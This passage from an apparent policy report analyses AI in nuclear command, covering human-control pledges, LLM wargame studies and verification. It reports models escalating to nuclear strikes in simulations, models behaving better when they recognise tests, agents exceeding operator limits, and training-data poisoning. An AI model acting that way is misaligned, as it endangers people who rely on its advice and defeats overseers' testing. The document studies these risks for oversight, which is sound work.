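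The remedy with the best evidence is to check a second source that doesn't use the same AI. Officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sources. SAC afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

The second source has to stay separate until it reaches the person who uses it. Even in 1980, data from the radars that tracked land-based missiles reached the other command posts only through NORAD. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the commander who judges whether an attack is real to remain separate from the one who runs the response. Governments could extend that separation to the software each commander uses.

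More time helps if people use it to check something. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. The people who trusted that software had years to question it. But in Brzezinski's case one minute mattered, because another source was about to contradict the first. According to the National Security Archive, Odom had argued in autumn 1979 against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough". Leaders can wait if they are confident that their forces would survive a first strike, and Horowitz thinks such confidence also makes states less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

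The option Podvig says is missing from the checklist would let an officer stop the process by declaring the system untrustworthy. It would be easy to add, but an enemy might deliberately create confusion so that officers would dismiss the true warning that followed. Hart and Goldwater raised this risk when they asked whether officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

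### A test that could settle it

Armed forces could answer much of this question with an experiment. They would randomly assign serving warning officers and senior officials to work with AI, without it, or with AI and a separate sensor feed. The organisers would plant realistic errors, including false alarms and attacks that the software misses. The errors would have to be rare, or participants would be on guard for them. American officers held 3,703 routine warning conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, so a few planted errors could be spread across weeks of ordinary-looking shifts. The test should run on a copy of the warning system, because test data on the live system caused the 1979 false alarm.

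The organisers would count how many planted errors each group caught and how many correct warnings it rejected. If the groups with AI did as well as the group without it on both measures, commanders could fairly claim that people still control the decision when they use that system. If the groups with AI caught far fewer errors, a government could technically keep its promise while its officers approved whatever the software showed them. Governments could publish these rates without revealing how the system works. The test would be less informative about presidents, who rarely rehearse a nuclear decision, choose among options with no known right answer, and would know during the test that nobody would die.

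## Whether AI models add dangers that a human decision does not remove

Better training and more time would help officers catch a machine's mistakes, but they still wouldn't know how often it makes them or what it tends to recommend. Language models are the hardest to assess because nobody wrote the rules they follow, so researchers have had them run imaginary countries and counted how often they use nuclear weapons.

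### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early war games. In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. After each day, a separate model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

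All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7 percent of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

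A higher score didn't always mean a more dangerous model. A peaceful step earned −2 points, a non-violent escalation 12 and a nuclear strike 60, so a country needed six peaceful steps to cancel one non-violent escalation. The score also added up the points for every action. In the calm scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without any violence, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite a few nuclear strikes, because GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions.

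In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a US–China crisis near Taiwan, with no nuclear options. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models were less like the experts.

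The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon do the targeting. The models' choices barely changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated discussions also had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", so a staff that used such a model to argue the other side of a question would have got very little disagreement from it.

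### Newer models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports the most detailed games so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

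In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some nuclear-level actions more extreme, to represent accidents.

The 95 percent figure counts every game that reached a limited nuclear strike or higher on Payne's scale. Two of the actions above that level are only threats, so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. One briefing told the leader that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". People might well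 have escalated under these rules too, but Payne ran no games with human players for comparison.

GPT-5.2 escalated more often in games with deadlines, the result most relevant to a president with six minutes to decide. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17 percent of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent of games. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories, some with the survival of the state at stake, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it seem far more cautious than it was.

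Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to a single decision. The model advises a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent has none, so launching always wins and brings no retaliation. Touchent tested nine models in three situations and four languages, with 30 runs of each. In one situation, the country was already winning comfortably. With the facts of that war unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all analysis in English, the English figure rose to 93 percent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37 percent.

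*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported much less escalatory results from far more data. The researchers were from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also works on military decision software. They wrote 151 scenarios, put real countries into them and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but chose to make a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent.

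The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see only one of those answers. Consistent answers are not necessarily restrained, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

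The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters.

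| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne | Play a national leader for up to 40 turns | 64 percent of games, possibly including some with threats only |
| Touchent | Advise a country that could launch without risk | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on situation and language |

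None of these figures is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear war. Part of the gap between them arises because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one, but most of it probably comes from differences in the rules and wording.

### What the games can show

League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they answer the title's question with "We Don't Know". Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate because they learn from scholars who write more about how states escalate than about how they calm down, though nobody has tested this. The software that acts as referee may also contribute. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, notes that in open-ended games a model's text determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result.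 Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform military plans without an auditable case for their safety, but recommends them as stress tests for models that might influence decisions.

War games can show that an AI model will recommend a nuclear strike under certain conditions, which is worth knowing before anyone installs it. That seems the right use for them, because they can't give the probability that the model would do so in a real headquarters, with different instructions and classified data. Companies have also replaced most of the tested models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

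A language model's tendency to escalate may not be much of a danger if users can fix it with a few words. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' calm scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and a setting that makes its answers less random cut it by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

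Their result is encouraging, but it comes from one model in one scenario, with ten runs per setting. It is also worrying, because if fewer than 50 added words can halve a model's escalation, a careless or hostile person could probably increase it just as easily. Touchent's instruction to reason in English accidentally had roughly that effect.

The most common objection to the games is that no government proposes to let a chatbot command nuclear forces. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, and in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), its announcement of the benchmark, Scale AI opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions at all. The objection is a good answer to anyone who reads the games as forecasts of a war started by a machine. But decision-support software could do much of what the models did, including forecasting the enemy's next move and recommending a response. A president could always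 reject a recommended strike. The harder problem is that a president who sees nuclear threats among the options in crisis after crisis may come to think of them as normal. Jensen and colleagues also worry about this effect.

### Faults in the models

A human analyst who is unsure usually sounds unsure, which warns the listener, but AI systems are known for "projecting confidence when they are wrong", as Kimball notes. Payne's games show how this could affect forecasts of an enemy's intentions. The models came close to the opponent's actual move in 51 to 66 percent of their forecasts, but badly underestimated it in 6 to 11 percent. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. Omissions may be even harder to catch than false statements, because everything the model reports can be true. A model also cannot reliably detect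 that an important fact is missing.

Su and colleagues observe that the shortage of real nuclear crises to learn from pushes developers toward large language models. Payne says the text those models train on includes the work of Cold War strategists who treated small nuclear weapons as usable.

The shortage of data on real attacks also makes warning software hard to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system catches at least 99 percent of large nuclear missile attacks, it would have to catch about 300 in a row, and none has ever happened. Test launches provide real data on single missiles or small groups, but a mass attack has to be simulated, and software that passes the simulation may still fail where the simulation is wrong.

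**Corrupted or spoofed data.** An enemy could tamper with a model's training data, possibly years before a crisis, or feed false signals to a sensor during one. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew a model's advice, and that the flaw would be hard to notice because the model is opaque. They also cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cyber governance, who expects people to doubt opaque software's decisions in an emergency. Officers might then dismiss a true warning.

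Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. If they are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 100 million days. If just 1 percent of their false alarms come from a shared fault, such as the same flawed model, it will happen about once in a million days, or a hundred times as often. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small overlap in faults can make the second system a much weaker check on the first.

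Using models from different companies would reduce the overlap, though perhaps not on every question. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on escalation, but no pair differed on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. Two models that agree may both be right, or may have learned the same thing from similar texts. We can't tell which from these tests because the scenarios had no correct answers.

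**Different behaviour under test.** Developers and outside evaluators have found that recent models often recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes behave better when they do. A model could therefore pass every safety check and still give worse advice in actual use. Testers can make an evaluation look more like real work, but they can't convincingly simulate a nuclear war. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine played the wargames, which presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A government that tested only the direct question could find the refusals reassuring, even though its planners might later describe the task quite differently.

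AI agents have also sometimes acted beyond the limits their operators set.

### Dangers that begin outside nuclear command

Many people fear that AI will help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, for instance by searching sonar recordings or satellite images. Su and colleagues have collected signs of this fear from several countries. In 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that AI and better sensors threatened US submarines, and argued for adding missiles on mobile launchers. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had written in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking such launchers.

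The fear of a disarming strike may be exaggerated. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, about five would survive on average. The attacker would need a 99.3 percent chance against each launcher to have even a 50 percent chance of destroying them all, assuming the outcomes are independent. This arithmetic supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about such a strike, but a state with few launchers has less of this protection.

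A frightened government might respond by adopting launch on warning. The United States suspects that China is moving toward launch on warning, and Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. Su and colleagues report no direct link so far between AI and China's early-warning work. If AI did lead a state to adopt launch on warning, people would have made that choice and the state would have kept its pledge, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

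Conventional weapons with AI can also hit nuclear-related sites. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistan with BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Kimball cites this as an example of the danger from autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting. His description goes further than the account by Su and colleagues, who describe AI in the missile but not in India's choice of target. A drone that picked its own targets would be worse, because it could hit a nuclear site that no commander had meant to attack.

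The Rawalpindi strike was dangerous partly because nuclear and conventional forces were entangled. China may have a similar problem. Analysts believe that data from its early-warning radars and satellites goes to joint theatre command posts, which also direct conventional operations. In a war over Taiwan, China could mistake a conventional American strike on such a post for the start of a nuclear attack, which is the misunderstanding that Klare and Liang feared.

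A state can also endanger itself by connecting its conventional and nuclear systems, a problem known as entanglement. Kimball warns that badly configured software meant mainly for conventional operations could then cause accidental nuclear use.

Cyberattacks make these misunderstandings more likely. AI can help attackers find weaknesses, and Kimball notes that adding AI to nuclear command gives them more to attack. The defender may not know what an intruder wants, because the same access can be used to steal information or shut a system down. In a crisis, leaders who suspect a planned shutdown may feel they have to use their weapons while they still can. Gryazin writes in a European Leadership Network commentary that AI and cyber tools together make it harder to distinguish between a malfunction, manipulated information and a deliberate attack.

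A convincing fake video of an enemy leader announcing a strike could reach a president through television or an adviser's phone, so its makers would not need access to a military network. Intelligence agencies could probably expose it eventually, but perhaps not within six minutes. The video would be most persuasive alongside a real warning, since each would seem to confirm the other. Accurate information can also do harm if there is too much of it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present-day AI could overwhelm leaders with information, magnify their blind spots and speed up escalation.

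### Which dangers the pledges and firebreaks cover

In the table, "covered" means that a government would remove most of the danger by fully following the rule. "Firebreaks" are Kimball's two main proposals, which would ban any physical link between warning AI and launch authority and ban AI from selecting nuclear targets.

| Danger | Narrow wording | Broad wording | Firebreaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
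| An AI agent orders a launch by itself | Covered | Covered | Covered | All three require a person, but only a physical barrier still works if the agent ignores its instructions |
| A model recommends a nuclear threat or strike | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | The president still decides; officers must control the advice if it is "critical"; the targeting ban doesn't clearly forbid ranking |
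| Confident false output | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | A person must check it or carry it across the barrier, but may believe it |
| Events missing from training data | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | People can question the result, but no rule supplies the missing data |
| Corrupted or spoofed data | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Checks help if the officer has a clean source; barriers stop a direct launch but not a false belief |
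| Errors shared across systems | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered | People can control every step and still see the same mistake; barriers only prevent an automatic launch |
| Different behaviour under test | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered | Neither wording requires tests; a physical barrier doesn't depend on their results |
| AI that finds submarines and mobile missiles | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The search takes place outside the searching state's nuclear command |
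| Conventional AI weapons that hit nuclear sites | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The attacker makes no nuclear decision and may have no nuclear weapons |
| Entanglement | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | The rules can limit a state's own shared software, but not an enemy's strike on shared systems |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered | A barrier can keep an intruder in the warning software from launching, but not from spying on the system or disabling it |
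| Fabricated evidence | Not covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Officers can check what goes into a briefing, but not everything a leader sees |

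## Whether the campaigns changed policy and whether promises can be checked

A promise can reduce danger only if it changes how a government behaves, and rivals can rely on it only if they can check it. Both are hard to establish for nuclear command. The origins of the promises are somewhat easier to trace, because several of the people involved have talked about them.

### Which came first

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body, made one of the earliest proposals in early 2021. Hruby and Miller proposed nearly the same thing that August in their study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), eleven months before France, Britain and the United States made their joint promise. Hruby had joined the US government by the time of that promise, so the idea had at least one supporter there, but Hruby's job was to look after the warheads and had little to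 do with drafting papers for an NPT conference.

Other outsiders had regular access to officials who might have worked on the 2022 paper. *Exploring the United Kingdom's Nuclear Responsibilities* (Cervasio 2022) describes a private dialogue in which British foreign and defence officials met campaigners and academics. It came out in May 2022, about two months before the three governments published their "responsible practices". CSIS's *European Trilateral Track 2 Nuclear Dialogues* describes a similar series for American, British and French experts, which serving senior officials from all three governments routinely attend. Some of the language in the governments' paper could have come from such meetings, but no official is known to have said so, and the governments described the promise as long-standing policy.

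The European Leadership Network (ELN) recommended a shared commitment by the five NPT nuclear powers in November 2023. The US government had already proposed one that June, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested that the five commit to keeping a human in the loop, along with other measures such as notifying each other of missile launches. Bell (2024), in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, reported a year later that the five had reached no consensus on any of these proposals. Bell, a State Department official, spoke at an event ELN hosted and promised to read ELN's new report "in more detail". This is good evidence that ELN had access to the people making policy, but poor evidence that it had shaped the pledge, which was already two years old.

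### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best case for outside influence is the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a "Track 2" dialogue on AI and national security, in which participants don't represent their governments. In April 2024 Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams agreed that humans must control, and take responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same thing seven months later.

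The teams met for years before they published anything. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among participants, describes some of their work. Early on, each team wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos were among the most useful exercises, because a government that believes its rival is ignoring the technology's faults has a reason to cut corners too. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote crisis scenarios that didn't indicate which country had caused the accident. One of the first involved AI and nuclear use. Later, American and Chinese participants sometimes played on the same team.

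Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said at the same event that the participants were proud that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle", without claiming that the presidents got it from them. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped to pay for the dialogue, went further and credited the progress to the glossary of AI terms that the two teams had published. That is hard to believe, because the glossary came out in August 2024 and Washington had been seeking the agreement since at least November 2023.

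Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, gives the American government's account of the sentence, which took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in other forums, so agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but doesn't credit them with the sentence, and insists that nothing can replace direct talks between governments.

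Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* supports this timing. The Biden administration hoped for progress on the subject at the Woodside summit in November 2023, but came away without even a formal set of talks. China may have been wary partly because the United States had already promised human control unilaterally, so it was offering nothing new in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from a rival. Still, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that Chinese officials showed signs of being receptive to the principle.

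Kahl had been the Pentagon's policy chief when it put the promise into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the American experts may have brought their government's existing policy to the dialogue. If the dialogue influenced anyone, it was more likely officials in Beijing, who could have learned from it that the American idea wasn't a trick. R. David Edelman, another participant, points out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let governments explore ideas with "total deniability". That helps a cautious government, but it also means that proof of any influence may never become public.

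The table compares the dates.

| Outside proposal | Official step | Timing | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI's co-chair asks for fail-safe reviews, March 2020 | Congress orders an American review, December 2021 | 21 months later | Documented, mainly by NTI, which worked with members of Congress on the mandate |
| NTI study proposes a promise of human authorisation, August 2021 | Joint paper, July 2022 | 11 months later | Plausible, but an official commission had proposed it first |
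| British dialogue on nuclear responsibilities, May 2022 | Joint paper, July 2022 | 2 months later | Plausible for the theme of responsibility; none known for human control |
| ELN study proposes a commitment by the five powers, November 2023 | US proposal to the five, June 2023 | 5 months earlier | ELN was backing an existing proposal |
| Brookings and Tsinghua teams publish their agreement, April 2024 | Biden–Xi affirmation, November 2024 | 7 months later | Plausible; participants suggest a link and Sullivan doesn't |
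| Kimball urges Trump and Xi to start talks on AI in nuclear systems, September 2026 | Understanding on military AI after Shenzhen, November 2026 | 2 months later | Probably coincidence |

The campaigners' best-documented success is therefore a review of American safeguards. Outsiders probably helped make the idea behind the pledges familiar, but governments had their own reasons to adopt it.

### What happened after the pledges

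MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are sceptical about Lima. They argue that each government thought it wise to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. In their view, the governments negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement". Brookings, which published this argument, also hosts the dialogue whose participants are proud of the result.

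If the pledges changed anything, the change should appear in doctrine, spending or talks, and there is some evidence of it in doctrine, at least in the United States. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions a prohibition in a White House national security memo from October 2024. The framework issued with that memo barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. This made a diplomatic promise binding on officials, though a later president can withdraw such a memo without anyone's approval. The memo came a month before the Lima agreement with China, so it can't be a result of that agreement, but it does repeat the broad promise of 2022.

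Other apparent changes continued existing policy. The Trump administration's 2026 report seemed to tighten policy by promising a human in the loop "in all cases", but Lawfare quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, using the same words in November 2023 to describe the posture review.

Senior officials have also been imprecise about what the promise covers. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had promised that only a human being would decide on nuclear use, and he invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. The three governments had promised considerably more than this narrow wording. Two months later, Bell quoted the broad wording in full, called it a "clear red line" and said Washington had encouraged China and Russia to make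 the same commitment. China agreed to the narrow version.

No public evidence shows that a pledge has changed what any government buys. If the United States seriously tried to carry out the broad wording, its budget for modernising nuclear command might include money for, say, a second sensor feed that doesn't use the same AI. But most of the relevant contracts are secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove much. Strategic Command used to describe AI as something it needed and now calls it "integral" to its mission. This doesn't break any pledge, but it means people now have more systems to keep under control.

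The record on talks is worse. American and Chinese officials held one official meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, called the attempt "shambolic". Sullivan is less critical but agrees that the meeting produced no significant results.

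No further official AI talks took place for more than two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, even though Sullivan had called Lima a foundation to build on. Officials from the five NPT nuclear powers met in Dubai less than three weeks after Lima to discuss their nuclear doctrines, but China's short account doesn't mention AI. According to Su and colleagues, Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment among the five, and the five powers' regular process had stalled after the invasion of Ukraine.

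Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new AI dialogue, and their governments set up the channel for it that September. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that the aim was to keep AI models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and Hass expects the talks to focus mostly on cyberattacks. Control of nuclear launches therefore does not seem to be their main purpose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is cautious even about cooperation on these other subjects. She told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

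After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". AsiaOne reports that the understanding also included other safeguards, but doesn't quote him describing any. His remark fits MacCarthy and Schonander's argument, because rivals can easily exempt a promise from their competition if neither has to give up anything to keep it.

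### Why checking is so hard

A missile silo is easier to check than an AI model because it takes months to build and satellites can photograph it. A model is a file that engineers can copy in minutes, retrain overnight, or remove before an inspection and put back afterwards. Sullivan makes the same comparison and adds that even someone who has the algorithm may struggle to work out everything it can do.

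A human-control pledge is harder to check than a ban on a particular program would be, because inspectors would have to establish what a person does with a program's output. Su and colleagues note that it may be harder to determine how far AI influenced a decision, and at which stage, than whether anyone used AI at all. In nuclear command, the decision may also never happen, so inspectors could examine only rehearsals.

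Secrecy makes this worse. An inspector who learned enough to confirm that officers can overrule a warning system would also learn how an enemy might confuse those officers or cut them off. The number of systems is also a problem. By one estimate, American nuclear command has about 250. Even if inspectors could examine any of them and always recognised forbidden software, they would have to examine 64, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding it if ten systems contained it, and 238 if only one did. No nuclear power would let a rival inspect even a quarter of its command system.

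Rules that nobody can check may cause disputes. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said at the Brookings event that governments spent years agreeing on responsible behaviour in cyberspace but, without the technology to verify compliance, ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules. He thought AI talks had made a better start because they paid more attention to technical safety, where both sides want the same thing.

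### What each method could prove

Publishing doctrine is the easiest step, and the UN General Assembly asked for it in resolution 80/23. A published doctrine would show only what a government is willing to say. But a detailed policy gives legislators, auditors and whistleblowers something to compare with practice, so a government that lies in writing runs some risk of exposure, though much more in the United States than in North Korea. According to RSIS, Pakistan, which abstained on the resolution, complained that it did not account for how much nuclear states differ in what they disclose about their command systems.

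**Exchanges of principles** could reveal that two governments mean different things by "control". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared the definitions each government had published, rather than trying to force agreement on shared ones. They started with six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "human-machine interaction". Dong Ting of Tsinghua said they also used "meaningful human control" this way, to find out where the two sides' ideas of risk diverged. Officials can do this too, though slowly. The five NPT powers took about ten years to produce their joint glossary of nuclear terms. Such an exchange would make a misunderstanding less likely in a crisis, but it wouldn't show whether either side practises its principles.

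**Joint exercises** would come closer to practice. One Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina proposes joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, and warns that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. An exercise could show whether a crisis channel works, whether the people at each end know whom to call, and whether officers ask for a second source before they believe an alarm. But no government would bring its real warning software, and officers who know that a rival is watching will probably follow procedure more carefully than usual.

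**Audits by a state's own auditors** could establish the most, because the auditors could see the real systems. A test with planted errors, for example, would give that state's leaders good evidence. But foreign governments would see at most a summary. Su and colleagues suggest that a few nuclear powers might share more, citing the 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States. That pair is probably the easiest case and the least useful, since neither country worries about an attack by the other.

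**Technical demonstrations that protect secrets** are the most ambitious option. Disarmament researchers have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Britain and Norway built a device that measured an object's radiation and showed the inspector only a red or green light.

Something similar might work for software. A government could register a cryptographic fingerprint of its warning program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. Years later, a trusted device could confirm that a program under test matched the registered one, without revealing the code. Inspectors could then run that program on invented data and see whether it ever acted without a person's approval. They would learn how the registered program behaved in the test, but they couldn't confirm that the bunker was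 running the same program or that no unregistered program existed.

Kimball's proposal to physically separate warning computers from the launch system is more specific than a promise of human control and easier to check. A government could show inspectors a mock-up of the arrangement and perhaps, one day, the actual cables. But none of these methods could show that a president reading a machine-written page had exercised independent judgement.

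Su and colleagues think these smaller steps are the most feasible way forward, because governments could later turn shared practices into formal commitments. They propose starting among allies with common standards for testing military AI, and adding exchanges of test results and joint centres for handling AI incidents in the longer term.

### Two older promises that nobody could check

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. The United States aimed its Minuteman missiles at the open ocean instead. Neither side could verify what the other had done, because a missile's target is data in a computer. The agreement took no missiles off alert, and crews could restore the old targets within seconds.

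The 1994 detargeting agreement still had a small practical benefit, because an American missile launched by accident would have been more likely to land in the sea. The agreement has also lasted, at least on paper. In the same 2022 working paper that contains the promise of human control, France, the United Kingdom and the United States stated that they don't target their nuclear weapons at any other state's territory. But in 28 years, detargeting hadn't led to anything stronger. It is probably the closest precedent for the human-control pledges, since both concern computer settings that a government can change quickly and in secret. However, the 1994 agreement required crews to change something, unlike the 2022 promise of human control and the Lima affirmation.

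In Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors on each other's territory. Both leaders had wanted cuts anyway, so the statement contributed little to the treaty, but it did no harm and may have helped them defend the talks at home.

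The leaders of all five NPT nuclear powers repeated the sentence in a joint statement on 3 January 2022 (reprinted with a comment in Gittings 2022, *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*). On 27 February, just after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a "special regime of duty". According to Hiroshima for Peace, Russia did not specify what steps it had taken, and a senior American defence official could not confirm any particular movement. Outsiders therefore had no better way to check this threat than the earlier promise.

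The sentence didn't prevent Putin from making nuclear threats, but it gave other governments a standard to hold him to. Britain, France and the United States called on Russia, in a joint statement published by the UK government, to recommit "in words and deeds" to what its president had signed. It is hard to say whether this harmed Putin. He endorsed the same sentence again in Shenzhen in November 2026.

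### How an unchecked promise might still work

Scholars of norms, the shared rules that states follow without a court to enforce them, wouldn't expect one sentence to restrain a leader at once. In the standard account, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in 1998, campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough have joined, others follow to protect their reputation or to avoid being the exception. Eventually officials stop thinking of the rule as a choice.

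The human-control pledge has partly followed this process. Three nuclear powers had jointly made the pledge by the summer of 2022, and seven of the nine have now made some statement on the subject. Meserole told the Brookings audience that the dialogue's founders had hoped for this pattern, believing that nonproliferation rules had begun as agreements between two countries and expanded from there. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua now proposes extending the US–China consensus to other nuclear powers, including Britain, according to aisafetychina. Britain had already made a broader promise two years before that consensus, so extending the narrower wording to it would add little.

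Sceptics reply that many states signed only because the promise requires little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states usually comply with agreements because these mostly require what they would have done anyway. If so, high compliance is a sign of a shallow agreement. This argument fits Lima well, and it would explain why the promise spread easily as a sentence but officials made no progress when they tried to negotiate something more specific.

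A promise can also work inside a government, and this is probably the most realistic way for the broad wording to have an effect. If an American general again proposed a smaller human role in detecting missiles, as O'Shaughnessy did in 2020, a Pentagon lawyer could now answer that the United States has publicly promised otherwise under presidents of both parties. The proposal might then be dropped without any public record, so neither the list of signatories nor the lack of talks would reveal the promise's effect.

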